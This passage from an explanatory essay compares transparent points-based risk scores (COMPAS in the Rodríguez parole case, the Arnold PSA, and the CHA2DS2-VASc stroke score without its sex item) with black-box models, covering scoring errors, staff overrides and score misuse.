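With a published table of points, Rodríguez could have subtracted the points for question 19 from his total to get his corrected score. COMPAS adjusts its recidivism scores to a local population before reporting them on a scale of 1 to 10. If it does the same for prison misconduct, he would also have needed the table for that conversion.

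A scale published by the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing in 2013 shows how such a challenge could work. Rudin's *Scoring Systems* reproduces its table of points. A 35-year-old man from Philadelphia might have four prior arrests, one of them for drugs and none for property crime, and a current offense that is fairly serious and does not involve property. He would get 1 point for being male, 1 for his age, 2 for his county, 2 for his arrests and 1 for the drug arrest, for a total of 7. Among people who had been incarcerated, 47.2% of those with 7 points were arrested again, compared with 55.5% of those with 8. If a clerk recorded five arrests instead of four, he would get 8 points. The broadest definition of "lower risk" that the commission considered stopped at 7, so he would no longer meet any of the definitions. He could prove the mistake with one line of arithmetic. He could also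 object that his county counts for as much as his four arrests.

A published table would not have solved all of Rodríguez's problems. It could not have shown that "no" was the right answer to question 19, which asks for an opinion, and it would not have forced anyone to act. His rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing in September 2016 that the answer should change, but nobody recalculated the score. Rodríguez went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the board granted him parole.

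Because the board released him despite the score, we can't be sure that a corrected score would have freed him in July. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), also by Wexler, says only that he "might have gone home much earlier". He left prison in mid-May 2017, about ten months after the refusal. Rudin presents the case under the question of whether a typographical error can lead to "years of extra prison time", which overstates the delay. Wexler also attributes the wrong answer to an evaluator's judgment, not a typographical error.

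If the company had published its formula, however complicated, a lawyer with a computer could have recalculated the score, but with a short table of points Rodríguez could have done it himself in his cell.

### What outsiders can check

Rudin, Wang and Coker (*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, 2018) used records from Broward County, Florida, to try to work out how COMPAS uses its inputs. They could calculate only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind its five subscales, and none of those on work, education or drug use. To isolate the effect of age, they looked at the lowest score at each age, assuming that the people with those scores had nothing else counting against them. These lowest scores seemed to fall quickly with age until about 33 and more slowly after that, whereas the company's documentation describes a straight line.

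They could not confirm this, because only the company has the formula. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether the low scores came from wrong data, wrong calculations or correct calculations based on answers they had not seen.

Outsiders know far more about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the "Arnold PSA" of the section on court records, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation completed in 2013. It predicts whether a person awaiting trial will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offense. It uses nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history, and its point values are public. The developers fitted it to about 750,000 cases, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019). Adding answers from interviews with defendants did not improve its predictions.

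The developers got the points by rounding odds ratios from a logistic regression. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds, so adding rounded ratios only approximates the regression. The totals for missed court dates and new arrests are then converted to scales from 1 to 6. The table gives the original rates for each.

| PSA score | Missed a court date | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|
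| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | 35% | 48% |
| 6 | 40% | 55% |

Anyone with suitable court records can calculate these scores and check whether the rates hold locally and whether they differ by race or sex. The developers reported similar rates for people in the same category regardless of race or gender. Published figures also let readers check claims made by the score's supporters. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from a project that helps courts use the score, says that even people with the highest scores are more likely to succeed than to fail. In the table above, however, 55% of those with the highest score for new arrests were arrested again. The guide may rely on newer data.

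The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, requires courts to calculate the PSA with software because it expects people to make mistakes with the points by hand. But one programming error can affect every defendant, so APPR requires courts that write their own program to try it on 200 test cases first. It also warns that automatic links to other databases can fill in the wrong facts. Because the points are public, a defense lawyer can still check the result.

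Even when a score's points are published, an error may not be caught in time. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in which an error in a transparent score contributed to the release of a person who then committed murder while on bail. They argue that errors are much harder to find in a complicated model. This is plausible, but nobody has counted how many errors go unnoticed in each kind of model.

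### Taking one line out of a stroke score

CHA2DS2-VASc, a successor to CHADS2, adds items for vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex (1 point). In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended dropping the item for sex, which turns the score into CHA2DS2-VA.

The society gave practical reasons, writing in its guideline that including gender "complicates clinical practice", according to *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*. It was also concerned that the line did not account adequately for people who are nonbinary, transgender or taking gender-affirming hormones, according to the review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*. The recommendation rests on expert consensus, the lowest of the guideline's levels of evidence. The difference in stroke risk between men and women with atrial fibrillation had also been shrinking, which was a statistical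 reason to reconsider the line.

The edit changes fewer treatment decisions than it might seem to, because some users of the old score already offset the extra point by setting a higher threshold for women. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men*, for example, counts a score as high if it is at least 3 for a woman or 2 for a man. A woman of 70 with high blood pressure scored 3 under the old system, just reaching that threshold. She now scores 2, and the new guideline recommends anti-clotting treatment for anyone with 2 or more, as *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* explains. For doctors who used these separate thresholds, a single threshold of 2 on the new score selects the same patients and removes the risk of applying the men's threshold to a woman by mistake.

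Two large studies measured how leaving sex out of the score affects its accuracy. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* followed 126,428 British patients who were not taking anti-clotting drugs and recorded 8,742 strokes and related events. The C statistic, which measures ranking as AUC does, was similar with and without sex, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 across the years studied. Konsta Teppo and colleagues compared the two versions in 144,879 patients in Finland in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*. The version with sex did better in 2007–2008, when women had the higher risk. By 2017–2018 the difference in risk had mostly disappeared, and the version without sex was very slightly ahead on most measures.

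A third comparison, by Champsi and colleagues, also favored the version of the score that omits the patient's sex. But its main outcome combined strokes and other clots with deaths from any cause, so it is weaker evidence about strokes alone.

The line for sex may still carry some information. In the British data, women with a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 or more had consistently higher stroke rates than men with the same score. These women qualify for treatment with or without a point for sex, but a single table of risks for both sexes would understate their risk. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* adds that women have often received too little treatment and tend to fare worse after a stroke, and gives both as reasons to keep paying attention to sex.

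A hospital could also retrain a black box without sex and measure the change in accuracy. But with the card, anyone can work out the effect on each patient in advance, because every woman's total falls by 1 and every man's stays the same. Retraining a black box could shift the influence of other features, so the hospital would have to run both versions on every patient to list the changes. The Finnish results show that points can become outdated, since a line that improved the score in 2007 no longer did so ten years later.

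### When staff overrule the score

Some of the scoring errors on the Oxford ward may have reflected clinical judgment. After a wrong alert, the next set of observations justified an alert 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correctly scored set with no alert. When staff failed to record a warranted alert, the next set needed none 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff noticed patients getting worse or better before the change showed in the score, and adjusted the scores to match.

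Errors near the threshold would predict the next result even if staff made them at random. One error can trigger an alert for a patient whose true total is 3, and that patient is also more likely than a patient with 0 to reach 4 next time. The study did not compare patients with the same true total, so it can't show whether this effect or good instincts among staff explains the result. Even if staff did have good instincts, 85% of their wrong alerts were followed by a set that needed no alert.

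Clifton and colleagues suggest giving "clinician concern" its own points, so that staff can record a worry without falsifying the total. The children's chart that Sefton and colleagues studied already had such an item.

Records from the American children's hospital show more directly how often staff followed the rule. A score of 5 or more required the nurse to call a rapid-response team. Staff did so 87% of the time before the software began adding up the score and 94% afterwards. Dean and colleagues do not report why staff did not call in the remaining cases, or what happened to those children.

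Under the PSA, the judge makes the decision, and each area writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release. APPR warns against local tables that recommend detention and against "bump-ups", which artificially raise people's scores. A court can therefore leave the published points unchanged and still override them through policy.

*An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* gives some idea of how much human judgment may worsen decisions. It compared New York parole decisions with predictions from a combination of machine-learning models, and estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests. The estimate depends on predicting how people the board kept in prison would have behaved. It is also limited evidence about the effects of overruling a simple score, because the study compared the board's decisions with those of a complex model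 that the board did not have.

Louisiana, by contrast, has reduced the room for human judgment. ProPublica reports that a new law lets a risk tool called TIGER block thousands of prisoners from early release, although the tool does not account for their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner whom TIGER rules out cannot persuade a parole board to look past the score, as Rodríguez did, however easy the score is to understand.

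### Wrong populations and known points

Staff can easily use a short card on people it was not designed for. In the children's exercise, they chose the chart for the wrong age group in 8 of 115 cases, which would have made the total unreliable even if they had added the points correctly. The software selected the chart from the date of birth and made no such mistakes.

APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) limits the PSA to adults with open cases who were arrested and booked into jail. The 750,000 cases behind the score included only people whom courts had released, so how detained defendants would have behaved if released is unknown. The published rates may therefore be less reliable for the kinds of defendants judges usually detain. A black-box model trained on the same records would have the same weakness.

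People who know how a score assigns points may also try to game it. The PSA is hard to game because defendants cannot change their age or past convictions after an arrest. But a score that uses only facts people cannot change gives them no credit for improving, which is the complaint about TIGER. By contrast, a prisoner can influence the answer to question 19 on the COMPAS form by behaving well, but the answer depends on the evaluator's opinion.

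Secrecy did not prevent misuse of that question or inconsistent answers to it. When Rodríguez compared results with other prisoners, he found some who had been violent within the past two years but had low scores for misconduct because their evaluators had answered no. People who fill in a form may have more opportunity to distort it than the people it describes, even without knowing the exact points. To measure how much accuracy a score loses when its points become public, researchers would need to compare places that use the same score but differ in whether they publish the points.
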